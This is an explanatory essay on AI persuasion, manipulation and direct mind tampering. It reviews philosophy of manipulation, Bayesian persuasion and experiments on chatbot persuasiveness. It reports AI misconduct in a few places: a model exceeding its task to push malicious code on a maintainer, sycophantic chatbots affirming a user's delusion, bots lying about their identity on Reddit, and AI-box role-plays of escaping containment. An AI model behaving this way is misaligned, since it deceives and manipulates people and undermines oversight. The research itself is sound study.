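# Defending Minds Against Superhuman Persuasion and Direct Tampering

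## What counts as an attack on a mind

An attack on a mind is an attempt to change what someone believes, values or does by bypassing their judgment. Older examples include propaganda, confidence tricks and brainwashing. AI chatbots can now hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of millions of people. Brain implants and minds that run as software would let an attacker alter a mind directly, without conversation. Nobody yet knows how well a mind can resist an opponent who understands it closely.

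### Three routes into a mind

The familiar way to influence a mind is through a message, such as an argument, a plea or an advertisement, that the target takes in consciously and has some chance to weigh. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Persuasion is superhuman when it works better than the best human persuaders can manage under comparable conditions. Part of the worry about AI is personalization, which means adapting a message to known or inferred facts about the recipient.

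People never weigh some influences because they don't notice them. When a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level, customers see it and may buy more of it without suspecting that its placement affected their choice. This is nonconscious influence, an effect on thought or behavior in which the person is unaware of either the stimulus or its link to their response.

Direct tampering bypasses the senses and changes a mind by acting on the brain or code it runs on, for example with an electrode or by editing a file. File editing applies to digital minds, which run as software and are either built from scratch or copied from the structure and working of a particular brain (an emulation). Digital minds would also be vulnerable to rewinding, which no human has ever faced. In rewinding, an attacker restores the mind to a saved state and runs it again on different inputs, as many times as needed.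 Philosophers know tampering mostly from thought experiments about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes this "global" manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of someone's mental states, from the everyday kind, and notes that few people have explored how the two relate.

Which defenses work depends heavily on how an attack reaches the mind. A filter can stop a message but not an electrode. Reflection, the defense everyone already has, works on arguments but does little against a stimulus that goes unnoticed. It may be worthless against an edit to a mind's code, because the reflection runs on the edited code too.

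### Terms from security

People who work on protecting minds have borrowed much of their vocabulary from computer security. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng, who direct the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford, define cognitive security as protection against "unauthorized access to and hazardous influence over cognitive processes", such as perception, reasoning and judgment. They emphasize these processes over the states that result from them. An attacker who changes the process influences every later conclusion. They also warn that victims may feel entirely autonomous because the attack has damaged the faculties they would use to notice it. This argument is plausible, but no measurements support it, and it fits tampering better than persuasion, since someone who has fallen for a sales pitch usually still has friends who haven't and can point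 out the problem.

The offense-defense balance, a notion from military strategy, compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent that. Encryption is the standard example of a balance that favors the defender, because adding one digit to a numerical key takes almost no effort and multiplies a guesser's work by ten. It is far from clear that minds have a comparable defense. New inventions can also shift the balance, so some arguments concern technological maturity, a state in which people or their successors have developed nearly every capability that physics allows. At that point, the losing side could no longer expect a new invention to improve its position.

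A cognitive firewall is an AI system that screens, annotates or blocks messages before or while they reach a person. Its main weakness is capture, in which someone gains control of a person's filter or adviser and uses it against that person's interests. Self-binding means restricting one's future choices now so that later pressure cannot change them. These defenses should protect deliberation, the process by which people work out, alone or together, what to believe and value.

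### What makes influence manipulative

Yin and Heng's definition depends mostly on the word "hazardous", which is hard to pin down. Two kinds of bad influence, deception and coercion, are fairly easy to distinguish. Deception gets someone to believe something false. Coercion works on a person's options, typically through a threat that makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse. Manipulation, the remaining kind, is harder to define. It is roughly influence that works by something other than the target's own assessment of good reasons, and philosophers have been arguing over a more precise definition since the late 1970s.

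One idea is that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would be a pure case if it worked as well as popularly claimed. But if the influence has to bypass deliberation completely, guilt trips and nagging don't count as manipulation, because the victim of a guilt trip does think about what to do. If any nonrational influence counts, the definition is far too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview.

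Concealment may be what makes influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. This definition works well online but less well within families, where a teenager may manipulate a parent by nagging for a new phone while hiding neither the method nor the aim.

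*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential. On this account, manipulators lead people into any kind of faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The model example is Shakespeare's Iago, who works Othello into a murderous jealousy. The pressure account starts from cases like a doctor who lets a patient see how upset he would be if the patient refused. Each account misses the other's best cases, because emotional blackmail involves no trickery and a well-executed misdirection exerts no pressure. Several philosophers count either one as manipulation, but this leaves unexplained why trickery and pressure should share a name.

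In a 2018 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Moti Gorin proposes that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The manipulator picks whatever will move the target, regardless of whether it is a good reason. Gorin adds that the target may be reasoning perfectly well throughout.

Three hard cases show where these accounts differ. In the first, a fundraiser truthfully tells a donor that she has superb taste, because people who have just been praised tend to give more. In the second, a mathematics teacher far cleverer than the pupil knows exactly which example will make a theorem feel obvious to the pupil, who cannot yet check a proof. In the third, a speaker argues for a conclusion using only true facts but leaves out those that count against it.

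| Is it manipulation? | Truthful flatterer | Much cleverer teacher | Speaker who selects true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the loose reading | No | No, the listener reasons throughout |
| Hidden influence | Not if the flattery is obvious | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if the warm feeling is out of place | No | Depends on who decides what counts as faulty |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
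| Failing to track reasons | Yes, if the praise has no bearing on the gift | No | Depends on which reasons |

The example of the teacher is the most relevant to superhuman persuasion. The pupil cannot see how the teacher's influence works and could not easily find out, so a strict hidden-influence account would count good teaching as manipulation. Gorin's account correctly does not, because an honest teacher would teach something else if the theorem were false. A gap in ability is therefore not an attack in itself. But the pupil cannot tell an honest teacher from an equally clever fraud, and lessons from either might feel the same.

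A flatterer can manipulate someone with true statements. Praise for a singer's voice is a good reason for her to audition, but when someone uses it to get her to sign a bad contract, it has nothing to do with the contract's terms.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines persuaders who are selective about the facts they share. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives it five conditions. The persuader aims to convince, and she sincerely believes her thesis is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the listener might count against it, she deliberately withholds that information for fear it will mislead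 him, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to do so. The last condition excludes trial lawyers and salespeople, since everyone knows whose side they are on. Breakey also partly excuses speakers who leave information out because they run out of time. He objects that Anna's method fails a "sunlight test" because it works only as long as Bob doesn't understand what she is doing.

Anna's case is a problem for Gorin's account because she follows reasons, as she sees them, in deciding what Bob ought to believe, but not in deciding what to show him. The general objection to reason-tracking accounts is that they are hard to apply until someone says which reasons influence has to track, whether objective reasons, reasons as the target sees them, moral reasons, or prudential reasons. Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. The book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews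 the existing attempts and raises the suspicion that none will ever succeed. Anne Barnhill advises finding the specific feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Her advice is more practical, and probably right for anyone designing a defense.

### The prosecutor and the rational judge

Even a very rational person can be vulnerable to much of this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. A prosecutor just wants convictions. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome truthfully. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why. She updates her beliefs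 by Bayes's rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability on new evidence, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

With no investigation she acquits everybody. With an investigation that always reveals the truth she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better than either. His best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the incriminating result, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, she calculates

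P(guilty | incriminating result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that 70 are innocent.

She is also right no more often than before. When she acquitted everyone, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants. Now she is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, which is still 70, but her 30 mistakes put innocent people in prison instead of letting guilty people go free. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the extra information from the investigation.

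Bayes's rule does constrain the prosecutor. The judge's possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her belief before it: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. Some honest investigation can produce any spread of final beliefs with the right average, so the prosecutor can choose the spread he likes best. He wants the judge certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only just willing to convict whenever she convicts, because more certainty of guilt wouldn't change her decision. For a decision with one threshold *t* and a starting belief *p* below it, the highest chance of conviction he can achieve is *p*/*t*, here 0.3/0.5. This method works only on a listener who isn't already doing what the persuader wants and whose choice would stay the same under small changes of belief. Many yes-or-no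 decisions meet these conditions, including many votes and purchases.

A rational judge does no worse on average than if she had ignored the prosecutor, provided her starting belief is sound and she knows how he built the investigation. Bob, in Breakey's example, does not meet the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, rationality does not give the judge control over what she ends up doing. The result also depends on the prosecutor controlling all the evidence, and an unexpected witness could upset his plan.

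The judge could also protect herself without reasoning any better if she could commit in advance to convict only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely. The same formula then gives a conviction rate of 0.3/0.9, or one in three. The prosecutor's best investigation becomes much more informative, and the judge is right about 97 times in 100. But when guilt is 60 percent likely, convicting is still the better bet, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will keep bringing cases where guilt is about 50 percent likely, so she needs some way to bind herself to the commitment.

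### What a defense should achieve

A mind that nobody could change would also be unable to learn from good evidence. If the judge in the earlier example ignored all evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100, even when an honest investigator could have helped her decide all 100 correctly. Immunity would also preserve any errors a person already has. For example, a recruit who joined a cult last year could not be persuaded by his family to leave.

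The standard has to concern how a change came about, because looking at whether the person ends up better off is not enough. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later opens new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. She may even be more autonomous overall, but most people would still prefer that the teacher had used another method.

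A defense succeeds to the extent that good reasons still reach a person and her mind is changed only by influences she would have accepted beforehand, had she known how they worked and been free to refuse them or ask for something better. Her acceptance is judged beforehand because an attacker who can edit values can also install approval of the edit. She must be free to ask for something better because the prosecutor's method works even when it is used openly. A defense that only makes an attack ten times harder still shifts the offense-defense balance, though such an estimate is of little use unless it assumes an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it.

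The obvious difficulty with this standard is that it rests on a hypothetical. Nobody can observe what a person would have accepted.

### An attempt at measurement

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI influence with the effects of deliberative polls, which many people already regard as a fair way to change minds. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If conversations with AI move opinion in the same direction as the polls did, that is some evidence that the influence is benign. A large divergence would be a reason to investigate further. The test is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move.

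The comparison data came from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, covering 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and the behavior of chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six large language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. According to Hewitt and colleagues' supplement, the only system instruction in the discussion group was not to disclose the model's name or maker, and the opening message suggested to participants only asked for a discussion partner.

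The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of participants said afterward that the model had changed their views. Answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the general policy questions and 1.30 points for the chatbot questions. Some of that movement is presumably just people answering the same question slightly differently the second time. Across the proposals, the average shifts tended to go in the same direction as the poll shifts, more than chance would explain (p = 0.02 for the policy questions and 0.01 for the chatbot questions). The travel group's shifts had no detectable relation to the polls. The six models had nearly the same effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 clearly lower on most measures of how accurate, compelling or enjoyable it was.

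The polls had reduced polarization, narrowing the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations barely changed that gap. The overall spread of opinion shrank after the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, although the growth was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a possible cause, but say their analysis doesn't confirm this.

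The data don't fully support the phrase "broadly epistemically desirable effects" in the paper's abstract. As the researchers point out, shifts in a similar direction don't establish a similar mechanism. Their p-values are evidence of whether an association exists, but reveal little about how strong it is. The poll results may depend on how the briefing materials were chosen, and all the participants were American. Opinion data also becomes outdated. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll, and 36 of the 65 proposals they kept are about chatbots, where things change fastest. A model might improve on a poll by supplying a fact that the briefing missed, and get a lower score for it. The researchers advise against training models to score well on the benchmark, which seems wise because a manipulator who knew the 65 questions could behave well only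 on those.

A benchmark that compares average shifts in opinion would also have detected no influence from the prosecutor. Convictions rose from none to 60 in 100 after his investigation, but the judge's average belief in guilt stayed at 30 percent.

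## How persuasive AI systems are today

In text conversations between strangers, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than the expert humans whom researchers have matched against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, several of them at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. It is much less clear that this happens outside experiments, and several writers argue that so far it mostly doesn't.

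### A contest with champion debaters

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 0-to-100 scale, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The typical discussion lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or one of the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group's answers.

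The human persuaders included gifted amateurs, elite debaters and professional canvassers. To find the amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

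| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best individual laypeople and debaters seem to have been less persuasive than the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, the largest was four points below the AI's. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

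The researchers then tried coaching. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table shows a smaller deficit for the uncoached debaters because it uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

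In the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants who talked with Claude were more likely to donate than those who talked with a canvasser, and the donors among them gave more.

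### Length and speed

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers delayed each AI reply by about 92 seconds in the second experiment and told the models to write only as much as a debater would.

Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If a model had completed a fraction *p* of its conversations with an average message length of *M*, and the goal was an overall average of *E*, they set the next target at

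(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, a model that was supposed to average 51 words but had averaged 57 by the halfway point would get a new target of 45.

With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, plus or minus about 1.6. Conversations with the slowed AI had as many turns as before, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop. But the AI conveyed much less information, with fact-checkable claims falling from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by little more than half as much.

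The number of claims also predicted how persuasive humans were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect. After controlling for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The slowdown was an experimental intervention, so it is good evidence that length and speed together produce the AI's lead, though it can't separate their effects. The evidence about the number of claims is more tentative, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders a number of claims to make, and a pattern in 13 averages reveals little about what sways any one person. Each extra claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or it might just look impressive.

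Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on what "comparable conditions" means. At equal length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The experiment held the humans back somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A real campaign could give its canvassers prepared paragraphs to paste. But speed is an advantage for anyone who uses AI to persuade, and it would be odd to ignore it just because humans can't match it.

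### More claims, less accuracy

A much larger project had already found that information was the main source of the models' persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions to see which affected how persuasive the models were.

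The researchers tested eight sets of instructions for the model. Some were based on well-known theories of persuasion, such as instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the other person's views before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

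The researchers also made models more persuasive by using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. People who could never afford to train a leading model can therefore still build a strong persuader.

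Conversation also makes AI systems more persuasive. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read single texts on ten divisive issues, and the texts by GPT-4 changed their views no more than neutral text did. That study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the result fits the larger study's.

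The 2025 project also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Training for persuasion also made the open-source models slightly less accurate.

The errors look like a by-product of cramming in claims, perhaps because a model that has used up its best evidence moves on to worse evidence. Falsehoods don't seem to persuade better. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the partner had lied (0.05). True and false claims were also about equally associated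 with persuasion. These listeners therefore had very little defense, if a good defense lets good reasons through and stops bad ones.

### Voters, and how long the effects last

Changing people's minds about candidates in a national election is harder than changing their minds about policy proposals, since many people have no firm view of the proposals. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Political advertising, on a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and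 Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In the ballot measure experiment, the effects reached double digits, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds.

Using facts was again among the best predictors of success, and discussing policy worked better than discussing personality. The models had instructions to stick to the truth, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That should have made them warier, but unlike most voters, they had also agreed to listen.

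About a third of the effect on candidate support remained a month later. In the 2025 project on policy issues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect lasted that long. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later.

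The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and only about two thirds of the participants in the policy experiments answered it. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the lasting effect is small, a single conversation ten months before an election would hardly matter, while one in the final week might. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

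### The missing effects

A persuader has to get someone's attention first, but experiments skip that step by paying people to take part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks that attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, a chatbot campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving between a quarter and a half would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest given that the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

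The most informative figures on AI persuasion come from campaigns that have tried it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one American campaign sent chatbot text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted. These conversations were far longer than any in the experiments, but there were too few of them to help a campaign much.

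Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But advertisements aren't conversations, and polling errors of that size could easily hide a swing of a point or two. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many campaigns had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report describes the models of 2024, and a secret campaign that works well is less likely to be reported. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has ever seen a bot change a mind online, but people could easily miss it because a good bot would look like a person.

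The stakes in the experiments were also tiny. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the donation study asked for fractions of a pound and may not predict how people treat larger sums. Linch's broader view of persuasion also includes building relationships, capturing attention and making an idea fashionable. By that standard, Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between a median person and a median professional.

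Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, which seems right for judging how much influence AI has had in the world so far. The lack of visible effects is a less reliable guide to what happens once a conversation has started. A response rate of 1.7 percent is evidence about political campaign texts, which people have long ignored regardless of who wrote them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the criticism, noting that their participants were volunteers, that the persuaders were strangers to them, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange without paying for it.

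### Where people are already listening

Linch recounts a test outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o under several anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98 percent of the forum's users did. In an OpenAI test on the same kind of material, contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The first percentile is based on minds changed and the second on ratings of the arguments, so the gap between them means less than it appears to.

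The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, because real manipulators would lie too and researchers in approved experiments mostly can't. That is a fair point about technique, but it doesn't answer the objection about attention, since visitors to this forum have asked to be persuaded.

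Many attacks don't need a mass audience. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, opens with reported cases from the past year. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own security tests, a model went beyond its assigned task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. But election results are a poor place to look for it, because someone who wants a job under a false name has to convince only one employer, who is already reading the application.

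Most persuasion fails at getting people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, so whoever controls a chatbot can skip that step. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86 percent of the participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. The failure to acknowledge the influence is more worrying than the 86 percent, because following advice is often sensible, but people can't guard against an influence they don't think they are under.

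### Delusions in long conversations

Conversations with AI can also harm people when nobody is trying to persuade them of anything. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* described the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Brooks talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him it was. He gave up the belief after describing the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

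Sycophancy is probably part of the explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at AISI, raises a similar concern about training that optimizes for people's short-term preferences. Gausen reports studies in which people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less. They became most attached to models that were only moderately relationship-seeking. This helps explain why someone might stay in a conversation for 300 hours, though none of it is direct evidence about delusions.

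It is harder to say how common the problem is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, since both conditions existed long before chatbots, and someone who is becoming manic may well spend more time talking to one. Transcripts such as Brooks's show that a chatbot can affirm and elaborate a false belief for weeks. To find out whether chatbots make delusions more common, researchers would have to compare people who use them with similar people who don't.

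## How far persuasion could go

In experiments so far, an AI persuader shifts a stranger's opinion on a policy question by about a dozen points in 15 minutes, and most of the shift fades. People who worry about superhuman persuasion usually imagine something stronger, from a tireless salesman to a voice that could make anybody do anything. The arguments for and against a high limit on persuasion apply much better to some of these possibilities than to others.

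### Levels of persuasive power

| Level | What the persuader can do | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary salesman | Sell a car to someone who came to look at cars | People don't discount a speaker too heavily for being a machine, and it has something to offer them |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders succeed through skill more than through circumstances |
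| Charismatic leader for everyone | Do the same across a population, with a different appeal for each person | The AI can reach most people, and individual tailoring works much better than sorting them into a hundred or so types |
| Hypnotist | Get people to act wildly out of character by means they can't follow | Human behavior has regularities that nobody has found yet, and they work on unwilling people |
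| Arbitrary control | Make anyone do anything the body is capable of | Words or sounds can produce an exact brain state, and the attacker can work out which words or sounds |

AI can now persuade about as well as a salesman, at least when people are already reading what it writes. But much everyday persuasion depends on offering something in exchange. An employer can offer a salary and a car dealer can offer a test drive, while an AI without money or a body can offer mostly its usefulness. That may be enough, because someone who has followed an adviser's good advice every day for a year will tend to follow the next piece too, even if the adviser has no special skill with words.

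Some people have led through charisma, but it isn't clear how much of their success came from their own ability rather than their circumstances. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian emperor and empress, who believed he could heal their hemophiliac son. Less desperate people saw what was happening, and some of them murdered him. Steve Jobs was famously persuasive, but his persuasion had little effect outside computers and phones. If success depends mostly on circumstances, a thousand people with a dictator's talent would not all become dictators. An AI could partly make up for this by persisting until circumstances changed, as Lenin did when he failed for years before a war gave him an opening. It could also back many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who got nowhere.

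Human hypnotists fall well short of the hypnotist in the table. By most accounts they need a willing, suggestible subject in a calm setting, and they can't get people to harm themselves or others. Some skeptics think the subjects are playing along. A better understanding of the mind might remove these limits, but influencing an unwilling person is probably a different problem from influencing a willing one, not just a slightly harder one.

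### Combining the best persuaders

One argument is that AI could become far more persuasive than any human without discovering new techniques, because nearly everyone is susceptible to somebody. A few salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are extremely persuasive to some people. If a single system could learn all of these persuaders' styles and pick the right one for each listener, it would succeed with most people, which no human persuader has ever done.

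The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which nobody has tested. Suppose ten great persuaders can each win over a tenth of the population. If falling for one is independent of falling for the others, a system with all ten styles would win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the same vulnerable tenth falls for all ten, it would win over 10 percent. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, and it determines whether such a system would endanger a vulnerable minority, as cult leaders do, or most people.

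The last premise is doubtful too. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, which a chatbot cannot easily copy, and words that persuade when a large, frightening man says them may not persuade when read on a screen. The system would also have to recognize which style suits which person. Tailoring messages to the listener has made them very little more persuasive in experiments so far, but those models had only one short conversation to use information about the listener, while a cult leader has months.

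Evolution also gives us a reason to expect less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. People have been persuading and resisting each other for as long as they have had language, and their success in having children partly depended on it, but there was no comparable selection for proving theorems. This suggests slower progress but doesn't establish a limit, because the persuaders our ancestors learned to resist couldn't talk to a million people at once or rehearse each reply a dozen times before giving it.

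### The AI-box games

The best-known attempts to test extreme persuasion are role-plays. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that people could not contain a dangerous AI by isolating it on a computer, because a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. To make the point, he played the AI and tried to talk a "gatekeeper" into letting him out.

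*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* explains that the AI player cannot offer real bribes or make real threats, and that a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours but can win by refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky won his first two games, then won one and lost two. Both losses were in games played for large sums of money.

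Other players have also had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI. In one of them, which ran to about 13,000 words, the opponent had put up $300 and would have owed another $750 for losing.

The wins show that a merely human persuader, using only text, can sometimes get someone to do the one thing they were determined not to do. Outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument or just thought that losing would be a useful warning to others, because the rules forbid either player to disclose what happened without the other's consent. Every gatekeeper also knew that no AI would escape. The persuader's losses in games played for real money suggest that this mattered, but there are too few to be sure.

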